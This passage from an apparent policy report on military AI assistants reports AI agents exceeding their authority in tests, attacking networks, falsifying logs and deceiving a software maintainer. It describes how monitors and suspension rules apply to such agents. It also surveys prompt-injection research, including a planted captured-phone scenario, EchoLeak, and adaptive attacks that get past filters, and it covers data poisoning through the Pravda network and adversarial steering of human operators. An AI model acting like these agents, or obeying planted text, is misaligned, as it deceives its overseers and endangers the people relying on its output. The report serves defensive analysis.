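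The threat of prison deters some people but has no effect on a model. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, but the Mythos 5 results suggest that telling it about the harm it will cause may not be enough to stop it.

Copies of a model share the same weights and tend to respond alike, so if one copy of a military assistant misuses its access under certain conditions, officials should expect other copies to do so under the same conditions. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% soon joined. A foreign intelligence service, by contrast, has to recruit human insiders one at a time, and most of the people it approaches may refuse.

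Models are easier to inspect than human insiders such as Teixeira and Ding, because investigators can restart a model from the moment before it misbehaved and change one fact at a time. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting. Written reasoning and logs are imperfect records, since Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for its attacks and the Hugging Face agents learned to falsify their logs. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsified actions, all on a small scale.

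The comparison with human insiders is therefore sound for the damage a model could do, but a poor guide to preventing it.

### Whether the tests are too artificial

Much of this evidence comes from unusual conditions in which testers had switched off the filters against hacking, told models to hack something, and sometimes given them tasks they could not complete. AISI acknowledges that its choices partly enabled the July incident, and that some of its instructions wrongly implied that the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face attack.

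The models reached real systems, including Hugging Face's servers and the Medicare portal, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real software maintainer. Some of AISI's agents also broke the rules even though they had all the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Armed forces make configuration errors too, and a cyber unit that used a model to attack enemy networks would probably want the filters against hacking turned off.

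Irregular, an AI security company, built a network for a fictional firm and gave AI agents routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups. In some situations, the agents began to attack the network. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. That count does not measure how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident.

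There is strong evidence that a capable model with hacking tools and a very hard task may exceed its authority. The evidence is much weaker for an assistant that only summarises reports, although the risk would grow if a unit let that assistant run code or contact other agents.

### Testing, limiting and suspending a model

Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the role it will have. Testers could ask the targeting cell's assistant to summarise a report in a folder it is not allowed to open, then check whether it replies that it cannot finish. A short test could miss the problem. If a model broke the rules at a rate of one run in 35, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's July exercise, a test with 20 runs would have a 56% chance of finding no violation.

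*A Systematic Survey* claims that no test before deployment can detect an AI insider. This is true only by definition, because the survey uses the term only for models that behave correctly in every test. AISI's results show that tests can detect some models that exceed their authority. However, passing such tests does not prove that a model will stay within its authority, especially if it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

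Narrow permissions limit the damage from problems that tests miss. The targeting cell's assistant only needs to read certain reports and post to one map, which it can do without internet access, an administrator's password or a way to leave messages for other agents. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for a shared service, and they used it to communicate. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace each action to one agent. But OpenAI's agents also broke through restrictions, so a unit has to watch for attempts to get around the limits it sets.

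Monitoring works only if someone acts on the alerts. OpenAI's tools detected suspicious behaviour on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but staff let the test continue. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised actions had started three days earlier. AISI is now adding monitors that can block an action during a test. A military unit would also need to store its logs where the model cannot change them, because many of the Hugging Face agents tried to alter theirs.

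A written rule for suspending a model would remove some of the discretion that failed on 27 June. Pistillo and colleagues want such rules to name the behaviour that disqualifies a model, remove its access promptly and require a formal review. In the targeting cell, the rule might suspend one copy of the assistant after a single attempt to open a forbidden folder, and suspend the model throughout the headquarters if a second copy did the same. Staff would then go back to reading the original reports, so the unit would need to keep enough people trained to do that.

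Officials also have to know where a model is running before they can suspend it everywhere. Cheri Benedict, the White House supply-chain adviser, suggested that agencies search their networks for AI tools using software already available through the General Services Administration, FedScoop reported. For the review, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the model and analyse its training data. The Pentagon would probably have to secure that access in its contracts, because a supplier may be reluctant to grant it after an incident.

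## Experiments with hostile content in material that AI assistants read

An adversary can mislead an AI assistant without access to it, as long as the assistant reads something the adversary wrote. Intelligence assistants are unusually exposed because much of their work is reading what adversaries write.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most software can separate commands from data. A database program, for example, can receive a search command through one channel and the search terms through another, so it never carries out the terms as a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any documents as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give documents less authority than the user, but this is a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome.

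It is also hard to tell from a text's meaning whether an assistant should obey it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, note that web pages are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. Military documents are similar. An operations order consists largely of instructions, which an assistant should report but not obey. But if a captain asks the assistant to complete a form, it should follow the directions printed at the top. A rule to ignore every instruction in a document would therefore make the assistant less useful.

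Attackers can put hostile instructions in pop-up windows as well as in plain text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests agents with pop-ups whose visible wording conceals what the attacker wants.

### How a planted report could change a summary

Suppose enemy soldiers leave a phone where they expect a patrol to find it. They have added a passage to its genuine messages, in which they ask any AI system reading it to leave out launchers in one valley. A translator copies everything into the targeting cell's report folder. The assistant later reads the phone's messages along with forty other reports, including a drone crew's sighting of launchers in that valley. If the assistant complies, its summary omits the sighting. The drone crew's report is still in the folder unaltered, but the major may read only the summary.

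The passage also stays in the folder, where it can affect later summaries. If the assistant posts to the shared map, another AI tool that reads the map will also lack the information that the assistant left out.

The enemy could instead fill the phone with false messages claiming that the launchers are decoys. The messages would be ordinary deception, with no instructions to the model. Even an accurate summary of them would mislead the major, so a defence that only looks for prompt injections would not help.

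### How often a single attempt works

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a close civilian equivalent. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user received an ordinary-looking summary without the deadline.

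This scenario was one of 41 in a public contest organised by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant carried out the harmful act and did not reveal it in its reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, contestants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

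Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. Newer models also do better against old attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of attacks copied from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models.

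*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the planted phone. Researchers put hostile text into invented source documents, then had models write compliance reports from them. The attacks worked 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and 84 to 90% against three small models with public weights. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions succeeded 30% of the time, while attempts to make it falsify a report succeeded in every trial.

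An injection can do damage even when it fails. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised an average of 19.6% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more resistant models, with 8.4% of runs compromised, but its task completion score fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. That drop might be enough for an enemy that only wanted to make the targeting cell's assistant less useful.

Small differences between such rates mean little, because the rates depend on how researchers score partial successes. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports 14,560 runs of an agent built on DeepSeek's software. About 5% of the attacks fully succeeded under both scoring methods, but a further 2.0% partly succeeded under one method and 7.3% under the other.

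### Attackers who can try again

Chen and colleagues, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, collected prompt injections that a browsing agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Their collection includes more than 32,000 pages built around these injections, so people are already using the technique outside laboratories. The injections rarely worked when copied unchanged. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each one for up to 64 attempts, using the agent's responses as a guide. The results for four of the seven models they tested are as follows.

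| Model | Success unchanged | Success after revision | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to cause an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

All the models were easier to trick into giving a wrong answer than into taking an action such as changing a file. This is a problem for the targeting cell, because its assistant mainly writes summaries and the hostile content on the planted phone only has to change one of them.

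The newest models are much harder to attack, but not immune. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including itself, in 100 scenarios. Argon resisted 150 attempts in 87% of the scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three recent models with public weights, resisted 150 attempts in only 1 to 5% of the scenarios.

Google had switched off its separate defences against injection for this test. The attacks also aimed at harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording a heart rate while booking a tutor, and a model might resist more strongly if the action looked dangerous. But the result depended heavily on the attacker. Within 150 attempts, attacks by Argon itself succeeded against Argon in 13% of scenarios, while attacks by weaker models succeeded in about 3% at most. A model that passes a test could therefore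 fail a year later against newer attacking models.

Armed forces face a difficult choice about whether to use open models. They can scan an open model's weights for backdoors, but the open models in these experiments were the easiest to deceive with a planted document.

### Flaws in two workplace assistants

Researchers have found injection flaws in products that large organisations use every day, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak that data without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's injection filter and a safeguard that removed links, then sent the data out through a Microsoft web address that the software allowed. Aim Labs found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it before anyone was known to have exploited it.

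Noma Security discovered a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise in June 2025. An attacker could put instructions in an ordinary shared document, email or calendar entry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. The assistant might then read them while searching the company's files for something else. Google fixed this flaw too, and OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes it as a hazard because no harm was reported. GenAI.mil launched with Gemini in the same week that the flaw became widely known, but there is no public report that GenAI.mil was affected.

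The Gemini flaw shows how a planted document can sit in a search collection until it is retrieved, much as a captured phone's messages could sit in an archive for years. It does not show how often such a document would reach a user. A search tool retrieves a document only if it seems relevant to the question, so the attacker has to guess what people will ask. Guessing may be easy in the case of the targeting cell, because an enemy can assume that someone will search for its launchers.

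The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that data theft of this kind is possible whenever an assistant can read private data, encounters hostile text and has some way to send data out. Blocking the way out would prevent the theft but not a false summary, which reaches its victim through the assistant's normal output.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant material for AI systems to repeat is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It has no connection to the Russian newspaper Pravda. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 65 per site per day. Yet one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to figures cited by The Decoder.

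So much output for so few readers would make sense if AI systems were the intended audience. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named the practice "LLM grooming". Its researchers called this motive only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Early in 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, questioned ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated falsehoods more than 33% of the time, The Japan Times reported. Other researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 and found a much smaller effect. Only 5% of the replies repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. In most of the replies that referred to these sites, the chatbot warned that the source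 was unverified or disputed.

The two studies used different false claims and different sets of chatbots, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Both tested claims that fact-checkers already knew to be false, and neither measured how often chatbots mislead people who ask ordinary questions.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the network. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) points out that Pravda produces no original content. A chatbot that repeats one of its stories may have found the same story on a state media site. The researchers who found the smaller effect blamed "data voids", topics with little reliable information, rather than successful grooming. Lawfare describes a similar process, in which a claim spreads across fringe sites until AI systems that search for it find little else.

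The data-void explanation is less reassuring for intelligence work than for the general public. Analysts often ask about things that few people have written about, such as a village near the front or a newly formed militia. An adversary could fill that kind of gap with far fewer than 3.6 million articles.

NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza, said the Pravda network targets the data that chatbots retrieve when someone asks a question, while the Alliance for Securing Democracy says the network's material enters their training data. The route matters because a unit could prevent retrieval by blocking the sites, but a model that had learned the claims in training would bring them onto any network where someone installed it. ExecutiveGov mentions the Pravda network in an article about data threats to the Pentagon's commercial models, but gives no example of a military assistant repeating its claims.

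### What a classified network keeps out

Outsiders have no direct access to a classified network that isn't connected to the internet. An enemy can't email the targeting cell's staff or share a file with their accounts, and it can't collect data that the assistant tries to send to a website. The attack on Copilot could not have entered such a network or sent data out of it.

Staff bring in captured documents, intercepted messages and public posts because these are valuable intelligence, and any hostile text in them arrives intact. Scanning the files for malware would not help, since a prompt injection is ordinary readable text. Copying material by hand also does little unless the person copying it recognises the hostile passage and knows why it matters.

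Isolating the network does deny attackers feedback. In the experiments with the highest success rates, attackers could see how the assistant responded and revise their text. An enemy outside the network may never learn whether the contents of a planted phone reached the assistant, so its chance of success with one document is probably closer to the single-attempt rates than to the 95% for Kimi K2.

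The enemy can still test attacks on the public version of a model, and the Pentagon has announced which companies supply GenAI.mil. In the contest, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. Testing attacks on a well-defended model is therefore useful even if the enemy is wrong about which model the targeting cell uses.

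The enemy can also plant more documents to raise the odds that at least one works. But each extra document gives analysts another chance to notice something odd, and if they found one planted passage, they would know what to search for in the rest.

### Labels, training and filters

Most defences against prompt injection try to help the model recognise text it should not obey. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences and let attackers adapt to each one. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from getting around a model's safety rules.

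| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Markers show the model which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Trained separation | Training teaches the model to treat documents as data | 96% |
| Filters | A second model looks for injections | 71% to over 90% |
| Repeated run | The system repeats the work without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

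Fixed attacks had succeeded against the source labels as little as 1% of the time, and against the trained model 2% of the time. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks arises because a fixed test reuses attacks that people wrote before the defence existed. A filter learns to recognise examples of such attacks, and the ones in the test are usually similar. An adaptive attacker searches for wording that lacks the familiar signs but still works on the model. In these tests the attacker could even see how strongly the filter scored each attempt as suspicious. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office policy, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless documents.

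*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly notes that a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones. Google therefore trained Gemini on a much wider range of attacks. The results for Argon suggest that training can make a substantial difference, although it did not stop every attack.

Filters also raise false alarms. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for injections in web pages, it wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 to 5% of clean pages, but the researchers' accuracy figures imply that it missed about a fifth of the attacks. A small detector trained for the task scored better overall than either model and wrongly flagged 1 to 7% of pages, depending on the format. Its makers tested it on web pages, so its accuracy on translated messages or patrol reports is unknown.

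A filter works best as a separate step before the assistant starts its task. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model detected it when researchers asked it to look for one. A separate check could have stopped many of these attacks, though an attacker who knew about the check could try to defeat both steps. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers but found that combining several did not solve the problem.

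### Permissions and independent checks

Limited permissions help even after an injection has deceived the model. Ordinary software outside the model can check each action against fixed rules. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) combines these checks with human approval and with tracking which data came from untrusted sources. If the targeting cell's software never lets the assistant delete a report, a captured message cannot make it do so, however the message is worded. A warning in the model's instructions is far weaker. According to the same study's estimates for open models, such a warning reduced the attacker's chance of success from 51% to 45% on the first attempt. By the tenth attempt it made almost no difference, and the chance was above 99% with or without it.

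Permissions can't stop the assistant from writing a false summary, because writing summaries is its job. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that isolate untrusted text from the part of the system that decides what to do. In the targeting cell, one model with no tools could read each report separately and fill in a form with the time, place and equipment seen. A second model would write the summary from the forms alone. The passage on the phone could then corrupt the phone's form, but neither model would read it alongside the drone crew's report. This design would take more computing power and lose details that do not fit the form.

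The most direct way to protect a summary is to compare it with sources the attacker could not have changed. A simple program could list every report that mentions a launcher and alert the major if the summary leaves one out. The program does not follow instructions in the reports, so the passage on the phone could not switch it off. It would miss a launcher described in unusual words, and it would not help if the planted phone were the only source. None of the experiments described here measured how many false summaries such a comparison would catch.

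An analyst has to trace each claim to where it began, because 150 Pravda sites can carry the same story and look like 150 confirmations. A drone image and an intercepted message that agree should be given more weight than a hundred copies of one article. Tracing public material is harder on an isolated network, where staff may have only the copied page and not the links that would show where it came from. Whoever copies the page should therefore record its address, its date and any original source it names.

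## Experiments and accident reports on operators who rely on machine advice

Human review is often the last safeguard against a false summary or a mistaken detection, but it can fail. A detector may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, and a tired analyst may accept the mistake. An adversary who controls what the detector shows may hide an important launcher. A conversational assistant may also persuade an officer to abandon a correct judgement. Most experiments have tested accidental or random errors, so their results are a poor guide to an attack, in which an adversary can choose the errors that people are least likely to notice.

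### Ways to shift an operator's judgement

An adversary could use a backdoor, an insider or a planted document to control what the targeting cell's assistant shows the major. The adversary could then mislead the major in several ways, some without any false statement.

| What the adversary changes | Likely effect on the major | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: a real launcher drops from second place to fortieth | She runs out of time before she reaches it | Checking a few low-ranked items at random |
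| Omission: the launcher is missing from the list | She does not look for it | Comparing the list with the original reports |
| Confidence: a weak identification carries a score of 97% | She skips the check | Comparing past scores with what proved true |
| False alarms: warnings arrive all night | She stops reacting to them | Noticing a sudden rise in warnings |
| Explanation: a false identification comes with a plausible reason | She judges the reason and not the image | Looking at the image first |

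An adversary can use false alarms to keep a crew from checking real threats, even if the system still reports every one. Suppose the system normally raises 20 warnings a night, 10 of them real, and the crew has time to check 20. If the adversary adds 180 false warnings, a crew that picks 20 at random will check only about one of the 10 real ones.

A convincing explanation can also do harm. In one set of experiments, researchers modelled how people combine an AI recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards particular decisions. The altered explanations had the intended effect, and participants often noticed nothing unusual.

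### How often people accept random machine errors

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested reliance on AI with a simple military task. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They saw pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

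Participants switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI.

But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants had also answered only 53% of the practice rounds correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. Telling people that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training" raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points on average, although the effect was larger among people who already trusted AI.

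Military evidence is scarcer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

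Kahn and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from the cadets' training, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%. They also took part three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. The cadets were also students rather than experienced targeting officers.

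Experience may help less when the right answer is harder to check. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82% and 46% correctly. A cadet could compare an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, but a radiologist has to use judgement. Finding a camouflaged launcher in a blurred drone image is probably more like grading a mammogram.

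### Machines designed to mislead people

The errors in these experiments did not adapt to the person who saw them, but the programs in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) learned how to steer people. The researchers first trained a model to predict people's choices in simple games. They then trained a second program against this model until it could push the model's choices in a chosen direction. Finally, the second program played against people recruited online.

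In one game, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. A program assigned the rewards to steer people toward a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 to each square, so neither was better overall. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen both equally often.

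In another game, 139 people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program controlled only the order of the shapes and had no information about individual players. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, where earlier players had made more mistakes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made with a random order.

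In the third game, a player could invest part of a sum with the program, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. One version of the program, whose goal was to keep as much money as possible, was tested on 209 people. It learned to repay generously at first, which encouraged larger investments, and then to cut repayments sharply.

An adversary might apply similar tactics to a military display without showing anything false. If it controlled the order of alerts, it could hold the important ones until the end of a long shift. It could also let an assistant give excellent advice for weeks before using it to mislead operators. The evidence for such an attack is still indirect, because the experiments were abstract games played for small sums. Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" in an announcement by CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked.

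The programs also needed a good model of their targets. Dezfouli and colleagues used data from 484 earlier players to prepare for the game with two squares. When they tested a program trained against a standard learning algorithm on their model of human players, it produced the intended choice only 58% of the time. An enemy would therefore benefit from records of what operators click, how long they take and when they overrule the machine. A unit has reason to protect those records even if they contain no intelligence.

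*Learning to Lie* (2025), a study funded by the US Army Research Office, is closer to the military problem because its hostile AI advised a team of people. The paper reports that the attack could harm the team's performance, but describes it as "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios" because of its limitations.

Later researchers used a language model to look for a hostile AI adviser in a team answering trivia questions. The instructions they gave the model, reproduced in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), describe an adviser that is hard to catch because it agrees with the team when everyone has the same answer and may side with the people who are wrong when the team is divided. Its overall accuracy could look respectable because it would be right on most of the easy questions.

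An assistant that behaved this way in the targeting cell might be right about most targets and wrong mainly about disputed ones, where its advice could decide the outcome. Staff should therefore measure its accuracy on disputed targets separately.

### Machines that persuade

A conversational assistant can also answer an operator's objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI persuades people in conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

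Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group of persuaders that person belonged to.

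AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from how fast and how much AI writes. An AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

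Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline would do little to protect a military operator, who may decide on a strike within minutes.

The participants in these conversations about public policy had little reason to check anything, whereas an analyst told that a truck is a launcher can often open an image or report that settles the question. The risk is probably greatest in planning, where an officer has to weigh many uncertain claims and may have no single fact to check. A unit could limit its assistant to short answers with a source for every claim. This would make checking easier but would not remove the risk, since the slowed AI still persuaded people as well as the coached debaters.

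### Applying the results to military operators

Military operators have training, colleagues and responsibility for the outcome, which might make them more careful than online volunteers. But they may also be exhausted, frightened and short of time, and online games do not reproduce those conditions.

Kahn and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how armed forces use AI. The cadets in their study received wrong advice, but nobody had selected it to deceive them. The people who played against Dezfouli's programs faced an adaptive opponent but were not performing a military task. There is little public evidence on how experienced officers, analysts or pilots respond to a deliberately hostile adviser. The civilian experiments are good evidence that people can be steered, but they do not show how often an attack on a headquarters would succeed.

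### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Accident investigations add evidence from real operations, although no adversary had compromised the system in the Patriot cases or the *Vincennes* case. Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies the objects on its radar. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

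On 23 March the display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed the missile was heading toward them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Ten days later, Patriot software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident attributed it to several causes. The software's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad, and the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising general threats and paid too little attention to false alarms.

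In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a mass missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones.

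Horowitz and Kahn likewise attribute the accidents to machine error, human error and an established practice of relying on automatic settings. Automation bias in individual operators is therefore only part of the explanation, and the mistake may be the organisation's if it ordered operators to trust the system.

### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, and the captain had only a few minutes to act.

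The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had shown the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code. One operator had reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft at the airliner's departure airport. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the crew had probably misread the data because they were stressed and expected an attack. The Navy was investigating its own ship, but the recordings support this part of its account.

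Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's account supports a weaker claim, that Aegis supplied the correct height and code but gave no identification for the crew to reject. The large screens did not show height, so the crew had to follow changing numbers on smaller displays to see that the aircraft was climbing. The investigators recommended adding height to the large screens.

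An adversary could exploit either kind of failure. It would try to cause a false classification if the crew trusts its software, as the Patriot crews did. A few ambiguous signals might be enough to mislead a crew that already expects an attack, even if the computer shows the correct data.

### Testing human review as a security measure

Suppose a unit wants to know how well its operators catch false recommendations. It shows them 50 random errors, such as a launcher in the middle of a lake, and 50 that a red team chose because they look plausible. The numbers below are assumed.

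| Type of error | Total | Caught | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 |
| Chosen to look plausible | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 |

If the unit tested only random errors, it would conclude that review stops most false recommendations. But an adversary who chose the errors would get twice as many past the same operators. The combined figure of 40% caught would also be misleading, because it depends on how many errors of each type the testers happened to include.

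The relative difference between strong and weak review grows when an attacker has to deceive operators repeatedly. If operators have an independent 60% chance of catching each error, the chance that five false recommendations all pass is about 1%. If they have a 20% chance, it is about 33%. Even weak review could therefore expose a long campaign, provided staff investigate the errors they catch rather than only correcting them. Weak review offers much less protection against an adversary who needs to succeed only once.

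*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) gives a reason to include operators in security tests. In a conventional penetration test, authorised testers usually try to break into a network or take control of a computer. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would also count an attack as successful if it makes the AI act against the system's purpose, even though every computer remains secure. In their example, an assistant reads planted text and downgrades a serious security incident, so the incident never reaches a human analyst.

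Testers do not count every mistake as a successful attack. They have to specify what the adversary can do, show a realistic way to cause the mistake and report how often it works. For the targeting cell, they have to follow a false recommendation all the way to the major's decision, because a test that stops when the assistant produces a false summary would not show whether review catches the error.

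The test also needs correct recommendations, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. Suppose 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right and 50 are wrong. An operator who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones will stop 40 errors but discard 190 correct recommendations. If the advice concerns incoming missiles, rejecting correct advice could kill more people than accepting wrong advice.

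The cadet experiment is weak evidence of how often people reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. They say they selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier trials with AI advice. Only about half of those trials would have had correct advice, so for the 44.4% figure to be right, cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count more likely includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

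### Training on machine failures

Operators become less watchful when a machine is nearly always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. The targeting cell may therefore be most exposed after its assistant has performed well for weeks.

One remedy is to let operators see the machine fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the decision aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly. The researchers cautioned that such training might not prevent every error. The sample was small, and no adversary caused the failures.

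Military trainers could plant plausible errors, of the kind a red team would choose, in the machine advice operators see. They should also include correct advice that looks surprising, or operators may learn to reject anything unusual. Exercises are safer for this than live work, because a unit that plants errors in live work has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them.

### Recording a judgement first and displaying uncertainty

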